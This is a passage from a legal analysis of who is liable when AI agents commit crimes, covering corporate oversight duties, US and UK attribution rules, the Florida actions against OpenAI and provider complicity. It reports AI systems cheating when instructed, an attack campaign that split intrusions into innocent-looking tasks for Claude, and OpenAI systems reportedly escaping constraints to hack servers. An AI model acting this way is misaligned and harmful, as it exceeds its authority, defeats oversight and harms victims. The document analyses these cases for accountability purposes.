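|---|---|---|
| Personal liability | Owes legal duties and can be sued | Owes none, so liability has to fall on people or companies |
| Dismissal | Can lose a salary and a reputation | Can be switched off, but has no salary or career to lose |
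| Refusal on principle | Can object, resign or contact a regulator | May refuse some tasks, but the user can often try another model |
| Colleagues | May notice the manager's mistake | May be copies of the same model and share the mistake |
| Reports | Often arrive while there is time to act | May arrive after thousands more actions |
| Limits on authority | Can exceed them and explain later | Software can block some actions in advance |

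Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling a delegate, may not work well on agents that make decisions very quickly, at large scale and in ways people can't interpret. Losing human delegates who would refuse improper requests on principle may be especially serious, because the AI models that Köbis and colleagues tested readily cheated when asked. Newer models may refuse more often.

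An agent can also work too fast for a reporting system that would be good enough for people. Boeing aimed to tell its directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as was practicable. At two actions a second, an agent could take 172,800 actions in that time. A daily report might help the company learn from a mistake but would come too late to prevent most of the damage.

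Much of the corporate model still works if the company relies less on the agent's restraint. Directors can decide what the agent is for, keep the power to stop it, choose what needs approval and make someone responsible for alarms. Fast or irreversible actions need limits that apply before the agent acts, such as a spending cap or a block on using unfamiliar passwords. Companies can enforce such limits more strictly on software than on a manager with a company credit card. They can also keep a more detailed record of what the agent did, provided the agent cannot alter it.

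### Whom the duties protect

Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, not to people the company harms. In her speech, Will defends this focus by arguing that a board answerable to everyone could justify almost any decision. Environmental, employment and consumer laws protect other groups.

For example, Boeing shareholders sued on the company's behalf, so the $237.5 million settlement went to Boeing itself. The families of the 346 people who died in the crashes received compensation separately, including $444.5 million that Boeing agreed to pay them in a 2025 deal with the Justice Department.

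If a company's agent copied a competitor's customer list, the competitor could not sue the company's directors for poor oversight under *Caremark*. It would need a different civil claim, and prosecutors would have to decide whether the company or its officers had committed a crime. But the directors could not defend the theft to their own shareholders by arguing that it was profitable. Delaware courts treat directors who knowingly make a company break the law for profit as disloyal, so the business judgment rule would not protect a board that told an agent to steal the list.

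## When an agent's conduct becomes the company's crime

If prosecutors conclude that the clerk with the bland summary committed no crime, they may still want to charge the clerk's employer, which ended up with a competitor's customer list. Courts convict a company by attributing to it what certain people did and knew, and American and British law differ on which people those are. Both are hard to apply when an AI agent did nearly all the work and the people who approved a few steps knew too little to be guilty.

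### Crimes by employees

American courts rely on a form of vicarious liability called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). It began as a rule about damages, but the U.S. Supreme Court extended it to crime in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers privately agreed to refund five cents so that a Detroit dealer would not ship by water. The federal Elkins Act banned such refunds and made railroads answerable for their employees' acts. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

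The railroad objected that neither its directors nor its shareholders had authorised a crime. The Court answered that the managers had authority to set prices, that the railroad profited from how they used it, and that a company can act only through its agents and officers. The civil rule the Court borrowed applies even when an employee disobeys express orders, so a memo telling staff to obey the law is a weak defence. The employee's rank doesn't matter either, so if a clerk approves an AI agent's sign-in knowing the password is stolen, partly to benefit the employer, the employer is guilty too.

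### Knowledge spread across several employees

When no single employee knows enough to be guilty, some American courts add together what several employees knew. In the best-known example, *United States v. Bank of New England* (Bownes, 1987), a federal appeals court upheld this approach. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a subpoena.

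The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a colleague knew another part and someone else knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The offence also had to be wilful, so the jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The bank was convicted on 31 counts, while McDonough and two head tellers were acquitted.

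The case supports pooling less strongly than it seems to. A teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Although the jury acquitted the head teller, it may have relied on what she knew rather than on pieces of knowledge held by several people.

Pooling could still help a prosecutor in a case about an agent. Suppose a technician knows that the agent signed in to a particular customer system, a salesperson knows that the system belongs to a competitor, and a lawyer knows that the competitor gave no permission. Together they know that the access was unauthorised, although none of them knows it alone.

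The agent's log might contain all of these facts, but *Bank of New England* concerned what employees knew, so a court could not simply add the log's contents to the employees' combined knowledge. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes ways to measure what a company knows when AI systems store and retrieve its information. Without a method like this, the law would treat a company as knowing less as it gave more work to agents.

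Pooling what employees knew also establishes only knowledge. Combining the warnings that several OpenAI employees saw before the July 2026 intrusions would not prove the intentional access that the main American hacking offences require.

### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

In British law, a company's criminal liability depends more on the conduct of its senior people. Until recently, prosecutors generally had to show that the offender represented the company's "directing mind and will". HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains that Parliament relaxed this test for economic crimes from 26 December 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the relaxed test to all offences from 29 June 2026. According to Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the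 organisation commits it too.

A job title does not settle who is a senior manager. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the term will probably cover people who manage all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or who play a significant role in deciding how to run them. Prosecutors need not show that the organisation knew what the manager was doing, according to Mondaq. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that the company can be guilty even when it is the victim of the manager's crime. American prosecutors, by contrast, have to show that the employee acted at least partly for the company's benefit.

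The two rules can give different results for the stolen list:

| Who knew about the theft | American company | British company |
|---|---|---|
| A head of sales who ordered it for the company | Guilty | Guilty, if sales is a substantial part of the business |
| A clerk who approved the sign-in for the company, knowing the password was stolen | Guilty | Not guilty under section 250 |
| A head of sales who ordered it only to help a private sideline | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
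| Several junior employees who each knew a part | Uncertain | Not guilty under section 250 |
| Nobody | Not guilty | Not guilty under section 250 |

The British rule gives companies an awkward incentive to assign serious approvals at checkpoints to people with little authority. Under section 250, a company risks conviction if a senior manager knowingly approves a crime, but not if a clerk does. Having reasonable procedures is no defence, as Hargreaves (2026) notes in *Section 250*.

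### What a prosecutor loses

An AI agent is not an employee or a senior manager, and it has no guilty mind for a court to attribute to the company. If employees had copied the list by hand, whoever signed in would probably have known that the password was the competitor's. When an agent signs in, the only people involved may be those who approved a few of its steps. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, warns in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that automation will increasingly protect companies from most civil and criminal liability if the law keeps equating a company's misconduct with that of its employees.

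Agents also leave prosecutors with fewer witnesses, because each employee an agent replaces is someone who might have testified. Part of the case against the Bank of New England was a teller's testimony about what a colleague knew. An agent's log of its actions may be more complete than employees' memories, but it does not show what anyone at the company understood.

### Treating the agent as an employee

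*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes filling the gap by treating some AI systems as employees. A company would "employ" an algorithm if it had substantial control over the algorithm and benefited substantially from it. The company would then be liable for civil or criminal harm the algorithm caused, as it would be for a human employee.

The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *New York Central* when it upheld the conviction of a railroad that had entrusted its managers with authority and profited from what they did. A company does much the same when it gives an agent access to its systems and keeps the contacts the agent brings back. Having only a few checkpoints would probably not show that the company lacked control, because it still chooses the agent's task and permissions and can switch the agent off.

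The test is harder to apply when the agent comes from an outside supplier. The deployer sets the task and receives the contacts, while the provider trains the model, can change its safeguards and collects a fee. Both might count as employers of the same agent. That would be coherent, but convicting a provider whenever a customer's agent broke the law would be harsh.

State of mind is a more serious difficulty, since conduct alone is not enough for most crimes. According to Slabe, Diamantis would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. That might work against a company whose agent had entered 40 competitors' systems, but not against one whose agent had entered only one. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove, and that the company's precautions would not affect its guilt, because respondeat superior treats careful and careless employers alike.

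In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) judges models of vicarious liability by criteria that include good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and explainability, and finds that most available models fail.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest other evidence to use in place of a mental state. They would treat an AI's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would then trace these features back to the people whose choices produced them. This avoids pretending that the agent has a mind, but it seems more useful for proving carelessness than intent. The lack of a spending limit shows that somebody failed to set one, but an agent can go after a competitor's list without anybody having wanted it to.

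### Officers with the power to prevent a violation

Under the American responsible-officer doctrine, senior people can be criminally liable for a violation they knew nothing about if they could have prevented it. The Supreme Court has upheld the convictions of two company presidents on this basis, one over mislabelled and substandard drugs in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and the other over food kept in a rat-infested warehouse in *United States v. Park* (1975). Slabe explains that such officers can be liable without having taken part in the violation, but have a defence if they can show they were powerless to prevent it.

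The doctrine determines who answers for a violation, so it could reach an executive who sets an agent running and looks away only if there has been a violation. The food and drug offences in these cases did not require a guilty mind, but using a stolen password to copy a customer list is a crime only if somebody acted with the necessary intent or knowledge. The doctrine would therefore be of little use until a legislature created an AI offence that required neither. According to Slabe, the Supreme Court has also largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory and public welfare offences with modest penalties.

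A legislature that created such an offence would have to define the "power to prevent" carefully. A clerk who can click "refuse" has that power in a narrow sense, because they can prevent the agent's next step. The presidents in *Dotterweich* and *Park* had far more power, because they could change how their companies worked. Their closest equivalent is whoever decides an agent's permissions and where it has to stop.

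### Failing to prevent harm

British companies can also be guilty of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud by people who act for them. The most recent of these offences, failure to prevent fraud, is in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Prosecutors must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

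Section 199 does not close the gap by itself, because somebody still has to commit the fraud. If an agent publishes 1,000 advertisements containing a false claim, and nobody at the company knows that the claim is false, there may be no fraud for the company to have failed to prevent. Slabe's proposal for AI, published in August 2026, removes the need for a guilty person. Prosecutors would have to prove two elements:

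- the conduct of an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, with no need for knowledge or intention on the system's part;
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, whether it released the system publicly or used it internally.

The company would have a defence if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm or materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe describes this as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof on the company. The offence covers internal use, so it could apply to intrusions like those of July 2026, which came from a test rather than a product.

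Slabe accepts strict liability for some violations, such as missing a reporting deadline, but not for this offence. A conviction expresses public condemnation, and it would mean less if courts convicted a company that could prove it had done everything right. Slabe also argues that strict liability suits activities with narrow benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, where society loses little if the law deters some of the activity. AI has much wider uses, so convicting both careful and careless developers would discourage valuable work.

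The argument about condemnation is stronger than the one about discouraging valuable work. Large damages can discourage such work as much as a fine can, yet Slabe is sympathetic to making AI developers strictly liable for damages.

Because the offence covers only defendants that developed the system, it leaves out many of the companies that decide how much people supervise it. The small company in the contacts example may have chosen the checkpoints, but the offence would not apply to it because it only deployed the agent. The provider could be prosecuted even if it knew nothing about the checkpoints. For cases like this, a better offence would hold each company responsible for the precautions within its control.

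### The Florida proposal

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crime. His office was already investigating OpenAI. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), the law could apply to businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system, including any that in practice decide its design, training, deployment or safeguards. A convicted company could have to pay fines, compensate victims and accept court-ordered monitoring. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) adds that a court could suspend a convicted business in some cases.

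Uthmeier's justification resembles Diamantis's test of control and benefit. "They design, they control, and they significantly profit from these AI chatbots," he said. His office did not publish the full wording or specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, so it is unclear whether a careful company would have a defence, as it would under Slabe's proposal.

It is also unclear what the AI must have done. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* describes products that "aid or abet" crimes, while the State AG Report refers to any system "involved in a crime", which could cover much more. A chatbot that tells a burglar when a shop closes is involved in the burglary, but few people would call that aiding and abetting.

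In September, Uthmeier's office was still working on the details of the proposal with lawmakers, and the Florida legislature would have to approve any bill.

### Would a few approvals count as reasonable procedures?

Suppose a company faces a failure-to-prevent charge after its agent copies a competitor's contact list, and it produces a record of five approvals, each with a name and time. The record proves that the company had a procedure, but not that the procedure could have prevented the harm. If the only relevant approval was for importing contacts that the agent had already copied, even a perfect reviewer could not have prevented the copying.

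The Bank of New England trial suggests what a jury might consider. The judge told jurors to look at the bank's efforts to inform employees of the law and check their compliance, its response to new information, and how it carried out its own policies. The written policies were good: a memo told head tellers to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, and the branch manual gave similar instructions. Bownes treated these documents as evidence that the bank knew its duties. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve every new data source could be evidence that a company knew the danger. If managers also knew that people approved without reading, the rule would do little to show that the company took reasonable care.

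A company could support its defence by occasionally testing its approvers with a harmless imitation of a dangerous prompt, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. If they refused 40 out of 50 such prompts, the company would have good evidence that its checkpoints worked. If they refused only seven, which is close to the rate in Anthropic's study, and the company changed nothing, the results would be evidence of its carelessness. Not testing would avoid that risk but make it harder to prove that the company's procedures were reasonable.

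A court would also have to consider what other precautions were available. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in that study, and including the commands that the testers refused would raise the total to only 89.6%. The testers were asked about individual commands, and a few well-informed decisions about larger steps might add more protection. Even so, a company that relied on approvals alone would have to explain why it had not also used an automatic check or blocked the agent from signing in to unfamiliar systems.

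A company's response to an earlier incident would matter too. Investigators told the Bank of New England in August 1984 that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, but the bank did not report the earlier ones until May 1985. The appeals court held that jurors could consider this delay as evidence of the bank's attitude at the time of the offences. A company that left its checkpoints unchanged after its agent's first break-in would have difficulty defending them if the agent did it again.

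Some companies might blame the clerk who gave the approval, arguing that the clerk failed to follow a sound procedure. That argument should fail if the prompt gave the clerk no reason to refuse. It would be more persuasive if the prompt named the competitor and the clerk had the time, training and authority to stop the agent.

### Objections to punishing companies

The railroad's lawyers argued in *New York Central* that fining a company for crimes committed by the people who control it means "punishing the innocent for the guilty", because the money belongs to the shareholders. The Supreme Court replied that the government could not effectively enforce the ban on refunds if only individuals faced punishment while the companies received the benefit. This explains why punishing companies is useful, but not why shareholders deserve to pay. Shareholders would otherwise keep the proceeds of the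 crime, which partly justifies the fine, although it may be much larger than those proceeds. Slabe sees pressure on shareholders and officers as part of the purpose of a conviction, because that is how it affects the people behind the company.

Other critics doubt that fines can punish or deter a company at all. Mukherjee and Chang trace this debate to the legal scholar John Coffee, who in 1981 used the old complaint that a company has no soul to damn and no body to kick. Uthmeier conceded when he announced his proposal that "you can't lock up a company behind bars", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

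Even a large fine deters a calculating company only if the chance of conviction is high enough. One count in *New York Central* concerned refunds of $1,524.99, at five cents per 100 pounds. The shipments would have brought in about $5,500 after the refunds, and the fine for that count was $18,000, about three times the revenue. If the company could keep the whole $5,500 as profit, the chance of conviction would have to be at least 31% for the fine to deter it. Crimes carried out by agents may be harder to prove, especially if there are few human witnesses.

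Courts can do more than impose fines. Slabe suggests that a court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or withhold one of the model's capabilities, or could put the company on probation and require it to build a compliance programme under supervision during that time. Such orders would address the source of the danger, but a regulator could impose many of them without a criminal trial. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, relies mainly on regulatory sanctions when a car breaks traffic rules while driving itself.

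The case for a criminal conviction therefore depends heavily on the value of public condemnation. Slabe argues that damages move money between two parties without marking conduct as wrong. Hugging Face, for example, worked with OpenAI to repair the damage from the July intrusions instead of suing. That may have been commercially sensible, but it left no public judgment on whether OpenAI's precautions had been adequate.

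*AI Accountability from the Outside In* suggests that AI may eventually lead to a system of corporate accountability in which managers' personal fault matters only marginally. This could protect clerks from taking the blame for a badly designed process, but it could also protect the executives who designed it. A company can be convicted without sparing its managers, as in *New York Central*, where the railroad and its assistant traffic manager were both convicted.

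## When the AI provider is complicit in a user's scheme

A company whose AI agent steals a customer list has probably rented the agent from a provider, which built the model, ran it during the theft, and charged for the service. A human contractor who knowingly did 80 to 90% of a theft for a fee could expect a conviction, but in most cases nobody at the provider knows about the theft.

An accomplice needs a guilty principal, and the user who planned the theft can be one, although a software agent can't. It is harder to say what counts as helping that user. Since 2023, the US Supreme Court has heard three cases against companies whose customers or dealers broke the law, and no justice voted against the companies in any of them. All three were civil suits and none involved AI, but in the first two the Court relied heavily on the general law of aiding and abetting, which also applies to crimes.

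### Social media, guns and broadband

In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms recommended its posts.

The Court's official summary, reproduced in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), defines aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had treated ISIS like any other user. Their alleged fault was mainly a failure to act, and the family could not identify any duty to cut off customers who used the service illegally. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh* quotes Justice Thomas's comparison with phone companies, which do not normally aid the drug deals that people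 arrange by phone.

In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. Justice Kagan accepted that the manufacturers know such sales happen. But Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not to the dealers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of the opinion, including the part where Kagan contrasts the manufacturers with a supplier that was complicit.

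In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. An AI provider would be in a similar position if its sales staff knew that a customer used agents almost entirely to break into other companies' systems and offered that customer a bulk discount.

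*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, is the closest case to one where a provider knew about particular customers. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of illegal file-sharing over two years. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement in that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

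The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a service provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way, and that there are two ways to show this:

- the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising the service as a way to infringe;
- the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

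Cox had done neither. Its warnings, suspensions and terminations, few as the terminations were, counted as evidence that it had discouraged infringement.

### What Cox leaves open

Part of the reasoning in *Cox* applies only to copyright. Thomas, writing for seven justices, was reluctant to extend liability because the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Federal criminal law does expressly punish people who aid a crime, so a criminal court has less reason to limit liability to inducement and tailoring. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* are better guides to what a prosecutor would have to prove.

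Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly excluded aiding and abetting from copyright law. In her view, a helper must intend the wrong to succeed, but a court can sometimes infer that intent if the helper goes ahead knowing that the result is substantially certain. Cox did not know enough to support that inference, because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the password. Some connections served hospitals, student housing or smaller internet companies with thousands of users.

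An agent provider can know much more than Cox did, because its logs may contain both the user's instructions and the agent's steps. Suppose one of the provider's employees reads a log in which a user tells an agent to sign in with a competitor's stolen password, and the employee leaves the user's account open. Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox would not excuse that provider.

The majority's rule would protect a copyright defendant even then. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accept that an internet provider would escape liability if a customer walked in and announced a plan to pirate music, but they point out that the local power company would too. They defend *Cox* for companies that only transmit data, and think the position of platforms that host content is less certain. Ochoa prefers Sotomayor's approach. He argues that the majority overlooked the difference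 between a product and a service. Sony had no further contact with people who bought its video recorders, while a service provider deals with its customers continually and may learn what a particular one is doing.

Lawyers disagree about how far *Cox* protects AI companies. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) compares AI platforms to internet access and video recorders because all have substantial lawful uses. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* treats the question as open, noting that copyright owners can reply that AI developers make deliberate design choices affecting what their models produce.

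The Court also did not rule on vicarious liability, which can make a company liable for copyright infringement it didn't know about if it could control the infringer and profited directly. The appeals court had rejected that claim because Cox's customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A provider that charges by the amount of work its model does is more exposed, since it earns more when a user's agent spends six hours copying protected files.

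### Carrying data and carrying out steps

An internet provider only transmits what its customers send, while an agent provider's system works out what to send. If an agent steals the competitor's contacts, it finds the password, decides where to try it, and copies the list.

This makes it harder for an agent provider to argue that it only failed to act. In *Taamneh*, the Court described the recommendation algorithms as infrastructure that treated all content alike. An agent is also available to everyone on the same terms, but it tailors its steps to one user's goal. A firm that sends a worker to do whatever the customer asks would be a closer comparison than a phone company.

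*Taamneh* also suggests that the amount of help matters. Courts consider knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. If a provider's system did most of the work in a theft, the assistance was so substantial that a court might accept less proof of what the provider knew.

Liability for helping with someone else's wrongdoing still requires some knowledge. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), the case that Congress told courts to follow in terrorism suits, an appeals court held a burglar's partner liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. She had kept the accounts and typed letters for his trade in stolen goods. She had not known about the murder, but she was liable because she knew that she was supporting something illegal. An AI agent could do all of that office work today, but its provider would not gain that knowledge just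 because its software did the work.

The size of the agent's contribution therefore seems most important once somebody at the provider knows something about the scheme. Under *Taamneh*, a platform that learns that a user is a criminal and does nothing has usually just failed to stop him. An AI provider that knowingly leaves a criminal's agent running continues to supply the steps of the crime. That is hard to call passive, although no court has decided the point.

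Special treatment for a customer would also matter. Suppose a provider gives some customers a version of its agent with fewer safeguards so that they can test their own defences. That purpose is lawful, and careful checks on who the customers are would support the provider's claim that it meant no harm. If the provider dropped those checks for a large customer after a warning, it would look more like the drug seller in *Direct Sales*.

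A company that publishes its model for anyone to download is in a position closer to Sony's when it sold video recorders. It usually can't see what users do with the model or switch it off, so it is less likely to become complicit by continuing to serve them. This doesn't make publication safer, but a rule that depends on knowledge can treat a company more leniently when it has given up the means of preventing harm.

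### Schemes that arrive in pieces

Accusing a provider of complicity is difficult mainly because the provider may never have seen a crime. According to Anthropic, the people behind GTG-1002 gave Claude technical tasks without the wider context, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

The theft of the contact list could reach a provider in the same way. In three separate requests, a user asks the agent to find the names of a company's sales staff, help with a sign-in that keeps failing, and remove duplicates from a spreadsheet. Office workers make requests like these every day. The second is criminal only because the system's owner has not given permission, and the conversation may not show that. A security firm hired to test a company's defences can lawfully sign in to that company's systems, but the provider can't see the contract.

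The requests may also come through different accounts or go to different providers, so that no company holds all of them. The user may not even be the provider's customer. If a software firm builds a product on a provider's model and sells it to the small company in the contacts example, the provider is two steps away from the clerk who approves the import. The gun manufacturers were similarly distant from the dealers, and Kagan counted this distance against Mexico's claim that the manufacturers knew which dealers were corrupt.

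Adding together what several of the provider's employees knew, as in the Bank of New England case, would not show that any of them intended to help the crime succeed.

The provider's defence is weaker when the agent divides up the scheme. A user may state the whole aim in one sentence and leave the agent to split it into 40 tasks, perhaps for other agents. The provider's records then contain the aim as well as the tasks. A person would still have to read the records before the provider could be said to know about the scheme, but a monitor that checked each task separately, without checking the original instruction, would be badly designed.

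### The monitoring dilemma

A provider that monitors its users will discover crimes and then have to answer for how it responds. Company lawyers could reasonably worry about that, and also about the risk of being accused of wilful blindness if the provider doesn't monitor.

The American cases make the second risk smaller than it sounds. Under *Global-Tech*, a wilfully blind person has to believe that a particular fact is highly probable. Every large provider knows that some of its users commit crimes, but that isn't a belief about any one of them. Under copyright law, online services are explicitly not required to search for infringement to qualify for the safe harbours that protect them from damages. Ochoa explains that courts have required knowledge of specific infringing activity before a host must remove it.

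Missing safeguards can be evidence of intent. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that two file-sharing companies could be liable for inducing infringement. They had pursued former users of Napster, a service known for piracy, and their advertising income grew with use. They had also made no attempt to filter out infringing files. The Court counted this against them but said it would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

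Once a provider does know about a user, what it does next matters more than how it found out:

| What people at the provider know | What they do | Are they accomplices under federal law? |
|---|---|---|
| Some users commit crimes | Offer everyone the same service | No |
| A monitor has flagged an account, but nobody has opened the alert | Leave the account running | Probably not, unless they believed a crime was highly probable and avoided the alert for that reason |
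| A user's agent is breaking into a company | Ban the account | No |
| A user's agent is breaking into a company | Leave it running briefly to trace the victims, and tell the police | Probably not, because they want the crime to fail |
| A user's agent is breaking into a company | Leave it running to keep the fees | Unsettled |
| A user's agent is breaking into a company | Help the user get better results | Probably yes |

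The unsettled case is much like *Cox* as the appeals court understood it. That court upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox knew that particular subscribers were infringing and kept serving them to protect its revenue. The Supreme Court rejected this as a basis for copyright liability. The appeals court's answer would be better for an agent provider, because the provider would be selling further steps in a crime it had already recognised.

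Human review does not automatically make a company an accomplice. The family in *Taamneh* alleged that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos before sharing advertising revenue with ISIS. The claim failed, partly because the complaint did not say what was in the videos or how much money was involved. The responsibility of a provider's reviewer depends on what the material revealed, which a record of approval does not establish.

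After detecting the GTG-1002 operation, Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. This response is strong evidence that Anthropic did not intend to help the operation, and it went far beyond what Cox did about its subscribers.

An agent can also do a lot in ten days. Anthropic did not publish the dates of the bans, so we don't know whether any account stayed active after staff understood its purpose. An investigator may have a good reason to wait, since banning one account immediately can warn the operators before anyone has found the others. A victim who lost data in the meantime might accept that the delay was not complicity and still want to know why the provider hadn't acted sooner. The response also came too late for the handful of organisations the group had broken into.

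The present rules therefore give providers little legal reason to monitor, because general ignorance is fairly safe and monitoring could give them knowledge that makes them liable. A better rule would protect a provider that looks for crime and acts promptly on what it finds. Copyright law's safe harbour for hosting companies includes the second condition, since it requires them to remove specific infringing material quickly once they know of it. This works less well for break-ins, because a provider can't undo the copying of a customer list.

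### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is testing how far the idea of an AI accomplice extends. On 21 April 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, which killed two people and wounded six. Phoenix Ikner is charged with murder and attempted murder. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) reports that on the day of the shooting he asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at the university and when its student union was busiest, and that he also asked about his gun and ammunition.

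*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) presents a legal theory based on Florida law, under which a person who "aids, abets, or counsels" someone in a crime may count as a principal if that crime is committed or attempted. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT had given factual answers with information widely available in public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful. She added that the company had proactively shared information with the police (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

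Uthmeier compares ChatGPT to a person, and a person who gave those answers knowing what they were for might well be an accomplice. But ChatGPT has no guilty mind in law, so prosecutors still need a human at OpenAI who had one, or some way to attribute one to the company. The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. Those records might identify someone who knew about the conversations. If they show only that OpenAI should have noticed and called the police, the case would rest on a failure to act, which is a weak basis for aiding and abetting under *Taamneh*. Florida's courts need not follow federal cases when interpreting state criminal law, but the state's standard jury instructions also require a conscious intent that the crime be committed.

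Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, expects OpenAI's staff to have a defence like the one in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. A California court held that this knowledge alone did not make him guilty, because he did not intend to further their business and had no special stake in it, such as charging them higher prices. Sheppard is unhappy with that outcome for AI, and suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full information about a highly foreseeable crime and still produces answers that clearly help. The hardest part of her proposal is deciding whom the state would punish, which she leaves open.

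The state also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, which does not depend on proving that OpenAI wanted anyone hurt. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the consumer-protection suit to the Florida courts in September.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for an injunction (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked other organisations' servers, sometimes without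 the company's knowledge.

That last detail helps the state's request for an injunction, since a company that doesn't know what its systems are doing may need a court order to control them. It would hurt a criminal case, because such a company is hard to describe as a willing accomplice. The injunction request appears to be the latest public step. The day after Uthmeier filed it, Rohrer (2026) still described criminal charges only as possible in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

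### Giving advice and doing the work

The Florida investigation concerns answers that an AI system gave to a person, who then decided to commit a crime and carried it out himself. Once an agent has its instructions, it needs no person to make that decision or carry it out. If it copies the competitor's list, the provider's system has itself performed the illegal act.

OpenAI's main argument is that a gunman could have found the same facts elsewhere, so ChatGPT's answers may have made little difference. This argument would be of little use to an agent provider, because no public source will sign in to a competitor's system and bring back 4,000 contacts for a sales manager.

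The provider also has more opportunity to intervene when its system does the work. Once a conversation about a planned shooting ends, the provider can do little except warn the police. But an agent depends on the provider's model for every decision, so the provider can stop it at any point in a run that may last hours.

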